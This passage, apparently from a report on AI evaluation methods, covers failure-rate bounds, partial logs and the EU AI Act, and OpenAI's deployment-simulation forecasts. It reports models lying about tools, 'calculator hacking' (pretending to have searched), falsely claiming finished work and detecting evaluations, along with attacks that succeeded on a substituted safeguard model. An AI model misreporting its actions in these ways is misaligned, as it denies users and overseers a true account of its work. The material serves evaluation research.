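The deployment distribution depends partly on which model the company releases. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but says it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Readers who follow this advice will give the stronger model a harder mix of work. Users may also change their prompts for a new model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz passes on a recommendation to review prompts written for earlier models, and to update or remove them if the new model does better without them.

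The failure rate can therefore rise when the system improves. Suppose an update cuts the customer-service assistant's failure rate in history-dependent cases from 55% to 35%. If history still mattered in 25% of cases, the overall rate would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%. But customers who used to phone about complicated disputes may now try the assistant first. If history comes to matter in 50% of cases, the overall failure rate is

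0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 5% = 20%.

Within each context the assistant is at least as good as before, so conditional stability holds once U records whether history matters. A budget based on the old assistant's logs would put the share of cases where history matters at 25%, but the new assistant needs a budget that covers how customers respond to the release. The company can calculate in advance that the updated assistant will have a higher overall failure rate than the old one if history matters in more than 42% of cases. Customers might still benefit if the assistant now resolves disputes that used to wait in a telephone queue.

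Attackers adapt on purpose. In the earlier example of a harmful task, a cap of 25% on expert use limited the overall success rate to 17.5%. Once other attackers learn the experts' methods, they can all use them, and the relevant rate becomes the experts' 55%. A budget around past use doesn't limit these attackers, so the ambiguity set should contain every context that an attacker could create.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Safeguards can change which model attackers face, too. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that the safeguards had substituted. Testing only the main model would have missed all of these attacks.

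### Dependent steps in long tasks

Agents often need dozens of steps to complete a task, and it is tempting to test the steps separately. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the evaluator has a bound of 2% on the deployed failure rate of each. If one failed step ruins the task and failures are independent, the whole task fails with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2%.

But nothing in the bound makes the failures independent. The table shows how much this matters.

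| How the step failures are related | Failure rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| Every step fails in the same 2% of tasks | 2% |
| Failures are independent | 33.2% |
| No task has more than one failed step | 40% |

The 40% is the sum of the failure rates of the 20 steps. It is an upper bound regardless of how failures at different steps depend on each other, provided that each step fails at most 2% of the time in deployment.

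Testing steps in isolation puts that proviso at risk, because later steps take place in a context that earlier steps have created. By step 15, an agent may be working with a long record of its own actions, or with a shortened summary of them. Anthropic lists very long trajectories among the blind spots of its audit, and notes that shortening the record can change how models act. Suppose the failure rate given success so far stays at 2% for the first ten steps but rises to 6% for the last ten. The whole task then fails with probability

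1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.94¹⁰ = 56%,

well above the 40% that looked safe under any dependence. Adding the earlier steps to U restores conditional stability, but if every test started from a clean state, the later contexts never occurred and overlap fails.

Budgets also grow with the number of steps. If the context at each step of a 20-step task may shift by a KL divergence of 0.092 nats given everything that came before, the whole trajectory may shift by 1.84 nats. A chi-squared budget of 0.25 per step grows to 1.25²⁰ − 1, or about 86. A density-ratio cap of 2.5 per step allows some trajectories to be 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million, times as common in deployment as in the tests. With budgets that large, the bound for the whole task will usually be close to 100%.

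The whole task is a better unit of evaluation than a single step. Y then records whether the task failed, U describes the conditions when it started, and the measured failure rate already includes the effect of dependence between steps. The evaluator gets fewer observations for the same computation, because 1,000 steps make only 50 complete tasks of 20 steps.

Tasks can also depend on each other, for example when several come from the same software project. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 projects. In 18.8% of simulations, treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of a difference between systems. Treating each project as a single unit reduced this to 3.5%.

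## What partial deployment records can and cannot show

Most companies have records of some real use, such as the conversations of customers who agreed to let the company keep them. An evaluator can measure failures in those conversations directly, without a deviation budget. Unrecorded use is harder to assess, because the reasons it wasn't recorded may also make it different from the recorded use.

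### Why context goes unlogged

Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep nothing. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party guide to the OpenAI model of that name, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can have zero data retention. Individual ChatGPT users can open a Temporary Chat or refuse to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. OpenAI may still hold these conversations for a while, but they count as unlogged if the evaluator is not allowed to use them.

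Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no records at all. When people run such a model on their own computers, the developer sees neither the conversations nor how many there were.

Other facts never come up in the conversation. If a colleague promised the customer a refund by phone, even a complete transcript may not mention it. Users may also leave out details, as many did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. A transcript also ends before the customer acts on the answer, so it may not show whether the problem was solved.

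Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with safety organisations or academics. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI lists three kinds of work it does with outsiders: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their own field. None of these descriptions mentions access to users' conversations.

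Records can also leave out the successes. Lin and colleagues cite US crash reports for automated vehicles, which count crashes without the miles driven and sometimes include several reports of the same crash. A study of Waymo's cars could calculate crash rates because it had the mileage, 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Customer complaints have the same problem as the crash reports. They can reveal a kind of failure that the tests missed, but the company can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many conversations took place and how many failures went unreported.

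### Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records, but its logging duties do not apply yet. They cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment or as safety components of certain regulated products. A shop's customer-service assistant would normally not count as high-risk.

A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (activemind.legal's *Article 19*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system (springlex's Article 26).

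These logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the regulated products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the logging duties belong to the chapter on high-risk systems.

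Large gaps in these records will remain even after 2027. The definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. A provider whose customers run the system on their own machines may not control any logs. The duty to keep logs also doesn't entitle an independent evaluator to read them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems, can order the operators it oversees to retain data it needs to check compliance, but such an order can't recover information that was never recorded.

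### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) is the most detailed public test so far of how much a developer can learn from its own logs. The researchers start with real conversations between users and an older model. They pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to that point (the *prefix*), and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate in the new model's deployment, which the researchers can check after release by applying the same grader to real traffic.

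The method replaces the testers' invented cases with the context that real users supplied to the previous model. It also largely avoids evaluation awareness. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work.

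The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They analyzed the three earlier models retrospectively.

#### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers mainly compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult cases drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They tested whether each method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

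The 13 cases come from three successive releases, and extremism accounts for much of the difference between the simulation and Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in this category, where the set produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. The simulation's lead is smaller if extremism is excluded (9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10) or if smaller changes are included (20 out of 27 against 16 out of 27).

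A much simpler forecast did better than Challenging Prompts. It assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average across them (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the gains and losses, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
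|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The researchers corrected errors in both comparison forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They had entered the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the forecast of no change look less accurate than it was. Even before the corrections, the revised forecasts had not shown a clear advantage over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.20).

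Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories guarantees that the unchanged-rate forecast was wrong by at least that factor in each of them. The simulation beat that forecast in only 3 of the other 9 categories. A developer can't use this split before release, because the developer doesn't yet know which rates will change.

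OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, which is low for behaviours this rare. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, where the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a decrease, but the behaviour became three times as common.

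An error of this kind affects the deviation budgets very differently. A density-ratio cap of 2.5 around the forecast would put the rate of calculator hacking at no more than 4.3 per 100,000, far below the actual rate. A chi-squared budget of 0.25 on outcomes would allow up to 208 per 100,000, and a budget of only 0.007 would have covered the actual rate. For rare failures, a chi-squared budget that looks small can therefore allow a very large relative increase.

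#### The same words in a different environment

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was released, then used it to replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the conversation prefixes came from the right deployment, any remaining systematic difference had to come from the replay environment.

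The environment caused more of the largest errors than the change in prefixes did. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

In the notation for the bounds, the prefix is part of what the evaluator observed, while the state of the tools and surrounding software is part of the context U. The replay changed U without changing the conversation, so even a complete transcript does not fully record the context.

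The effect of changed prefixes may not stay small. The study compared successive chat models with broadly similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities changed greatly. Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in use, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change between successive models. Updates to OpenAI's instructions for the model may explain some of this variation. An evaluator who uses old logs as the reference distribution therefore has to state which weeks they come from.

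Agents make the environment harder to copy because one task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The imitation improved when this model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. With all of these, a detector shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them and 50% expected from guessing.

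OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison is easier to trust than a forecast of the actual rate, because flaws in the simulated tools may affect both models similarly. But OpenAI's employees are an unusual group of users, so the result may not hold for customers.

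#### Misbehaviour too rare to appear

A replay can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of one million. At the scale OpenAI used, it considers the method unsuitable for behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. If their automated audit noticed anything that appeared at least ten times, this rules out new kinds that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. Only one case supports that assumption. In a retrospective test, the audit of a simulated deployment would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but the behaviour was fairly common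 in that model.

### Public conversations as a substitute

An evaluator without a developer's logs could replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from people who used free versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

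That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but some of the errors behind the average were large. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The sampled conversations contain little of the context in which an agent works. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

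Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, leaving it out made forecasts of misaligned conduct only fairly slightly worse, raising the average error from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of how often models concealed uncertainty worsened the most.

An outsider who replays WildChat still cannot tell how large the error is. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate it only because they had OpenAI's private data to compare against, and they ran the replays through the same safety systems as the live product. Williams and colleagues are unsure whether WildChat would predict other companies' models as well, since it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models.

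### The conversations that OpenAI left out

The ChatGPT forecasts covered only part of the use of OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues excluded:

- conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- use through the API, which other companies build into their own products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
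- conversations with file attachments
- conversations by OpenAI's employees.

The researchers had good reasons to filter the traffic, including privacy and technical limits, and they say their rates best represent the filtered traffic. But they applied the same filters to the conversations they replayed and to the real ones they used to check their predictions. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well filtered conversations predict other filtered conversations. Because the filters removed Enterprise conversations, every number in the study would have been the same even if Enterprise customers had encountered ten times as many fabricated facts.

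The excluded uses also differ from the included ones in ways that plausibly affect whether the model fails. A conversation with an attachment depends on a document that the filtered sample does not contain. A company that uses the API can give the model its own instructions and tools. The overlap condition may not hold for these contexts.

### A bound for partly logged use

Let c be the share of deployment cases with usable logs, r the failure rate in those cases, and f the unknown failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate is

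c · r + (1 − c) · f.

Since f must lie between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between cr and cr + 1 − c.

Suppose the customer-service company has logs for 60% of its cases, and the assistant failed in 10% of the logged cases. The overall failure rate is then between 6%, if the assistant never failed in the unlogged 40%, and 46%, if it always failed there. The upper limit is the same contamination bound as before, with unlogged cases in place of the untested context.

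The width of the range is 1 − c, the unlogged share, no matter how many logged conversations the company reads. In the next table, the logged failure rate stays at 10%.

| Share of cases logged | Lowest overall failure rate | Highest overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 46% |
| 80% | 8% | 28% |
| 90% | 9% | 19% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 10.9% |

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 20%, the company would need logs for about 89% of its cases. It would also need to know c, the share of cases logged, which requires a count of all cases, including those whose content it did not keep. Nobody has that count for an open-weight model that people run at home, so the logged failure rate alone rules out almost no overall failure rate.

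Under this formula, correcting the errors of deployment simulation would hardly change the worst case. Williams and colleagues do not report what share of all use their filtered conversations represent. If it were 60%, the forecast for calculator hacking would imply an overall rate of at most 40.001%, and correcting the 21-fold error would raise that limit to 40.02%. Better forecasts for the logged conversations are useful for many purposes, but almost all of this limit comes from the 40% of use outside them.

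### Assumptions that narrow the range

The range of 6% to 46% requires no assumptions about the unlogged cases. The company can narrow it by assuming that those cases resemble the logged ones in some respect. Suppose its logs record whether history mattered, and the logged failure rates are again 55% when it did and 5% when it did not.

| Assumption about the unlogged cases | Overall failure rate |
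|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| The assistant fails as often in each context as in the logged cases | 8% to 28% |
| The same, and history matters in at most half of them | 8% to 18% |
| The assistant fails as often overall as in the logged cases | 10% |

The second row applies conditional stability to logged and unlogged cases. The unlogged failure rate must then lie between 5% and 55%, whatever the mix of contexts. The third row also limits that mix. The company might be able to justify this limit using its order database, even if it may not store the conversations.

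People make the assumption in the last row when they report the logged failure rate as if it applied to all use. A weaker assumption is only that the same request fails equally often whether or not anyone logged it, which lets the evaluator reweight the logs to match the mix of unlogged requests. The logs can't confirm either assumption, because they contain no outcomes from the unlogged cases.

A deviation budget can also limit how far the unlogged contexts may differ from the logged ones, but the evaluator must specify whether it covers deployment as a whole or only the unlogged cases. In the running example, history matters in 25% of all deployment cases. If it matters in 10% of the logged cases, it must matter in 47.5% of the unlogged ones, which make up 40% of deployment. A chi-squared budget of 0.25 covers the shift from the logged cases to deployment as a whole and gives the correct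 overall bound of 17.5%. The shift from the logged cases to the unlogged ones requires a larger budget of 0.25/0.4², or about 1.56. An evaluator who applied the budget of 0.25 to the unlogged cases alone would report an overall bound of 13%, which is too low.

### Consent and context

A difference that large can arise from ordinary choices. Suppose 72% of customers without relevant history agree to logging, but only 24% of customers with relevant history do, perhaps because they have had a dispute with the company. If history matters in a quarter of all cases, the company logs 60% of cases, and history matters in 10% of those. The logs match the company's tests perfectly and show the same 10% failure rate, but the true rate is 17.5%.

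People often choose privacy because of what they want to discuss. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern about WildChat, whose volunteers may have avoided sharing more sensitive uses. Organisations' privacy choices can also depend on what they use a model for. According to the guide to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers a Business Associate Addendum, a contract for handling US patient data, for eligible services with zero retention or modified abuse monitoring. The logs are therefore likely to exclude some medical use because of its subject matter.

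Selection can also make logged use look worse than unlogged use. Customers might share a transcript because they want someone to investigate a bad answer, while satisfied customers don't bother. An evaluator who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether the logged failure rate is higher or lower than the overall rate.

The timing of consent also affects which records remain. If customers decide before a conversation starts, their choice can depend on their history but not on how the conversation goes, whereas if they can delete it afterwards, a bad answer may lead them to do so. Suppose half of the customers whom the assistant fails delete the conversation, and nobody else does. A true failure rate of 17.5% would then appear as about 9.6% (8.75/91.25) in the remaining logs. Recording the customer's history would not correct this, because within each context failures would still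 be more likely to be deleted than successes.

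## Designing tests that vary the missing context

The customer-service company can't read conversations that it never recorded, but it can give its test customers a history. Suppose it starts from the blank-account tests, with their 5% failure rate, and adds 200 tests in which the customer has an earlier promise or dispute on file. The assistant fails 110 of them. This puts the failure rate in history-dependent cases at 55%, with a 95% margin of error of

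1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 6.9 percentage points.

Without these tests, the company's bound at a 25% share of use was 28.75%. Replacing the assumed 100% with the measured 55% lowers the bound to 17.5%. Using the upper end of the interval, 61.9%, gives a bound of 19.2%. If the company won't commit to any limit on the share, the worst case falls from 100% to 55%, or to 62% after allowing for sampling error.

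A few tests bring most of the gain. The next table uses the upper end of the interval and an assumed failure rate of 55% on the history tests, however many are run.

| Tests with history | Margin of error | Bound at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.75% |
| 20 | 22 points | 23.0% |
| 50 | 14 points | 20.9% |
| 200 | 7 points | 19.2% |
| 800 | 3 points | 18.4% |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If the company writes only 20 histories and runs each with ten different requests, results from the same history will tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 200 tests provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the bound rises to 21.5%. For the same number of tests, writing more histories lowers the bound more than reusing the same ones.

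### Crossing several contexts

A *factorial design* runs each task under every combination of the chosen contexts. If history, retrieved documents and an incomplete request can each be present or absent, every task has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With 100 tasks, this makes 800 runs, and each run helps to measure all three effects. For example, comparing the 400 runs that have a history with the 400 that don't measures the effect of history. Both groups contain the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel out.

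A smaller plan changes one thing at a time from the plain version. It needs only four versions per task but leaves the combinations untested. Suppose an incomplete request alone raises the failure rate from 5% to 15%, and history alone raises it to 55%. Adding the two increases predicts 65% for cases with both. The true rate could be 90%, perhaps because the assistant fills the gap in the request with details from the wrong order. Without a test of that combination, the only guaranteed upper bound on its failure rate is 100%.

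Testing every combination of contexts soon requires a lot of testing, since ten contexts that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 versions of each task. An evaluator can test all combinations of the few contexts that seem likely to interact and test the others one at a time, as long as the bound treats the missing combinations as untested context.

### Sixteen versions of a medical question

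Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ran a factorial test of OpenAI's consumer health tool. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results. They then varied four details in every combination: a misleading comment from a friend or relative, an obstacle to getting care, the patient's race, and the patient's sex. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses. For each one, the tool had to choose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

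Some details had large effects. In cases where doctors accepted either of two levels, the misleading comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Objective findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but they didn't help in every kind of case. Errors in non-urgent cases fell from 95.3% to 34.4%, while the tool underestimated 56.2% of emergencies with findings and 46.9% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-support banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood test results, an effect few testers would have guessed.

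The tool underestimated the urgency of 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% of those with white patients. This gap was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about −8 to +14 points. An evaluator computing a worst-case bound would have to allow for a difference of 14 points, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is zero.

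The headline result, that the tool underestimated 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 responses to only four cases about two conditions. One of these conditions, an asthma attack, accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also started every prompt in a new conversation so that memory would not carry over. This avoided a confound, but it meant the tests never included account history. They also fixed the answer format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, running the 60 cases through six other models and varying both the wording and the answer format. The table shows the share of recommendations within the acceptable range.

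| Wording of the case | One-letter answer | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 84.4% | 78.7% |

If the effects of rewriting the cases and replacing one-letter answers with free text were additive, making both changes would give 84.4 + 80.6 − 81.8 = 83.2%. The actual figure was 78.7%. On the four emergency cases, the share of underestimates rose from 17% to 50% with both changes.

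Part of that rise may come from the grading. Every free-text response graded as an "underestimate" advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders placed in the 24–48 hour category. An evaluator who varies the context should therefore check that the grades mean the same thing in each context.

The effect of memory can also depend on the instructions a model receives. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compares giving a model its complete conversation history with retrieving a limited amount of it. With DeepSeek, the complete history scored 0.090 lower under one set of instructions and 0.011 higher under another. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored lower under both. The comparison uses only ten conversations, but it gives the company a reason to test memory with the instructions that the finished product will use.

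Some context changes how good an answer is without changing the answer itself. When Kempermann and colleagues told graders about users of medium vulnerability, safety scores for health advice fell by about one point out of seven, while scores for financial advice barely changed. An evaluator can vary this kind of context with little extra work by regrading saved answers.

### Choosing test sites against a feared shift

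Realistic trials are expensive, so the company may be able to afford them in only six of its forty shops and must choose which six. Social scientists face a similar choice when they select schools or villages for an experiment. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, bounds the error from this choice and uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to select the sites.

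Let S be the selected sites and Q the population in which the policy will operate. X now stands for what the planner knows about each site, and U for everything else that influences the result. Suppose the result changes by at most L per unit of distance in X or U. The expected squared error of the experiment's estimate is then at most

L² · [W(S_X, Q_X) + η]² + σ².

W is the Wasserstein distance between the known characteristics of the selected and deployment sites. η is the average distance between the distributions of U within pairs of selected and deployment sites, where the pairs are matched as closely as possible on X. The last term, σ², is sampling variance.

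Suppose a failure rate changes by at most 2 points per unit, W is 2 and η is 3. The systematic error is then at most 2 × (2 + 3) = 10 points. A selection that matched deployment perfectly on X would lower this bound to 6 points if η stayed the same. But η also depends on which sites the planner selects, so a selection that reduces W could increase η. Bouyamourn's method minimises only W, because nobody can calculate η when planning the study.

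The planner first states a direction in which deployment might differ, such as towards poorer schools, and a limit on how far. The method then works as follows:

1. Select the sites that best match the full list of candidates.
2. Search a grid of allowed shifts for the one farthest from the selected sites.
3. Add that shift to a list, and select the sites whose greatest distance from any shift on the list is smallest.
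4. Repeat the search and selection until further rounds can improve the worst case by no more than a chosen tolerance.

Bouyamourn proves that this procedure always ends and comes close to the best possible worst-case distance. The remaining error depends on the tolerance and the grid spacing.

One simulation used data from 75 schools in Tennessee's STAR experiment on class size. Each run drew 40 schools as candidates and altered the data for the other 35 to make them more disadvantaged. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect, in test-score points, for shifts of up to three standard deviations.

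| Selection method | No shift | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouyamourn's | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |
| Best of the five others | 0.37 | 1.38 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Random | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |

The second simulation used a study in rural Morocco, where small loans had raised yearly profits from self-employment by an average of 2,006 dirhams. Bouyamourn gave more weight to villages with poor market prospects, which turned the average gain into a loss of 723 dirhams under the smaller shift and 2,252 under the larger. With six pairs of villages, the method's error under the smaller shift was 2,181 dirhams, compared with 2,517 for the next best method. Under the larger shift, the method's error was 1,660 dirhams, compared with 3,611 for the next best.

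These errors are still large. If the error under the smaller shift was optimistic, the selected villages would have shown a gain of about 1,460 dirhams when the true effect was a loss. The method also used the true direction of the shift, which the competing methods did not have. Bouyamourn calls knowing this direction unrealistic in practice. The simulations therefore show the value of knowing the direction, but the method still needs to be tested with a wrong one.

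The company knows that real customers have more history than its test customers, so its trial should include shops with many returning customers, even if those shops are not typical. It can then reweight the results when it wants an estimate for the average shop.

### Finding out which contexts to vary

The people who already do the work are the obvious ones to ask about missing context. Staff who handle refunds, for example, can say which messages they never answer without opening the customer's account.

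Holmes and colleagues propose a more formal process, context specification, which draws on interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Language models can summarise the written material, but the process usually relies on people to describe informal workarounds and time pressure. It produces a *Context Brief*, which records how the work is done, who makes which decisions, what remains uncertain and what evidence could resolve that uncertainty. *CIRCLE* (2026) describes a six-stage evaluation process that includes context specification.

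Holmes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. They turn a manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework into something to measure, productivity. The example is only on paper, so it doesn't show that a brief would uncover contexts that developers missed. An evaluator would also still have to turn the brief into test conditions. A fair trial would have some teams design tests with a brief and others without one, then compare which failures each group anticipated.

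*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives more specific advice. It recommends that evaluators reach the system the same way its users do, with the same tools, filters and safeguards. The test environment should also reproduce memory, including earlier interactions that may affect behaviour, and imitate the responses of connected tools. For the test cases, the institute recommends listing the categories and variations in advance and sampling from each. Following this advice would move the company from absent context to recorded context, provided it labels each case. The institute gives no measurement of how much the advice improves predictions. It also recommends comparing synthetic cases with real user logs, which evaluators can't do for context that wasn't logged.

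*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications helped people plan meals, plan trips or read about television series without learning the endings. NIST tested each kind of application with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and *field testing*, in which ordinary users pursued a goal in their own words.

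NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). The scores below are averages over the five annotator questions used in both the scripted and field tests.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Field testers |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The trip planner appeared safer with scripted prompts than with field testers, while the meal planner appeared riskier. The meal script probably explains some of the difference, since seven of its eight prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs, including for a vegetarian and for someone with coeliac disease. The pilot shows that field testing is feasible and can raise or lower a score. It can't show which score is closer to real use, because the field testers were also following instructions.

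Reva Schwartz, who helped write the plan for NIST's pilot, now directs the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which aims to run such tests on a much larger scale. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) plan to have thousands of remote participants work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants would report when they adapted, ignored or abandoned the system's output. The researchers would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same scenarios and compare the two to see what people contribute to the result.

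This design would suit an evaluator who needs to know how users change a failure rate, as users did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. So far it is a proposal. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page lists no completed trials.

### Unimagined and imitated context

Nobody can randomise a context that nobody has thought of. If such contexts make up a share e of deployment, the contamination bound applies to them, and the company's 17.5% becomes

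(1 − e) × 17.5% + e.

This reaches the company's 20% limit when e is only 3%. The 55% worst case with no limit on history also assumes that every real case resembles one of the two kinds tested. Without that assumption, the worst case is 100% again.

An evaluator can get some idea of the danger of omitting a context by setting aside one that the tests do cover and checking how well results from the others predict its failure rate. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose a similar check for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. They would rank the agents on five groups of tasks and see whether the ranking held on a sixth. They have planned a controlled pilot but have not run it.

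They also cite results from an earlier competition between such agents. For planning, teams' rankings on public and hidden tasks had a correlation of 0.69, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, with only 13 teams and an uncertainty range of −0.64 to 0.45. Even a successful check would cover only contexts that someone had thought of.

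Imitated context may also be easier than real context. With the longer real histories described earlier, the assistant fails 63% of history-dependent cases. If these make up 25% of all cases, its overall failure rate is 19.5%, which exceeds the 19.2% upper bound calculated from the 200 invented histories. More tests with invented histories would widen the gap, because the bound would approach 17.5% while the true rate stayed at 19.5%.

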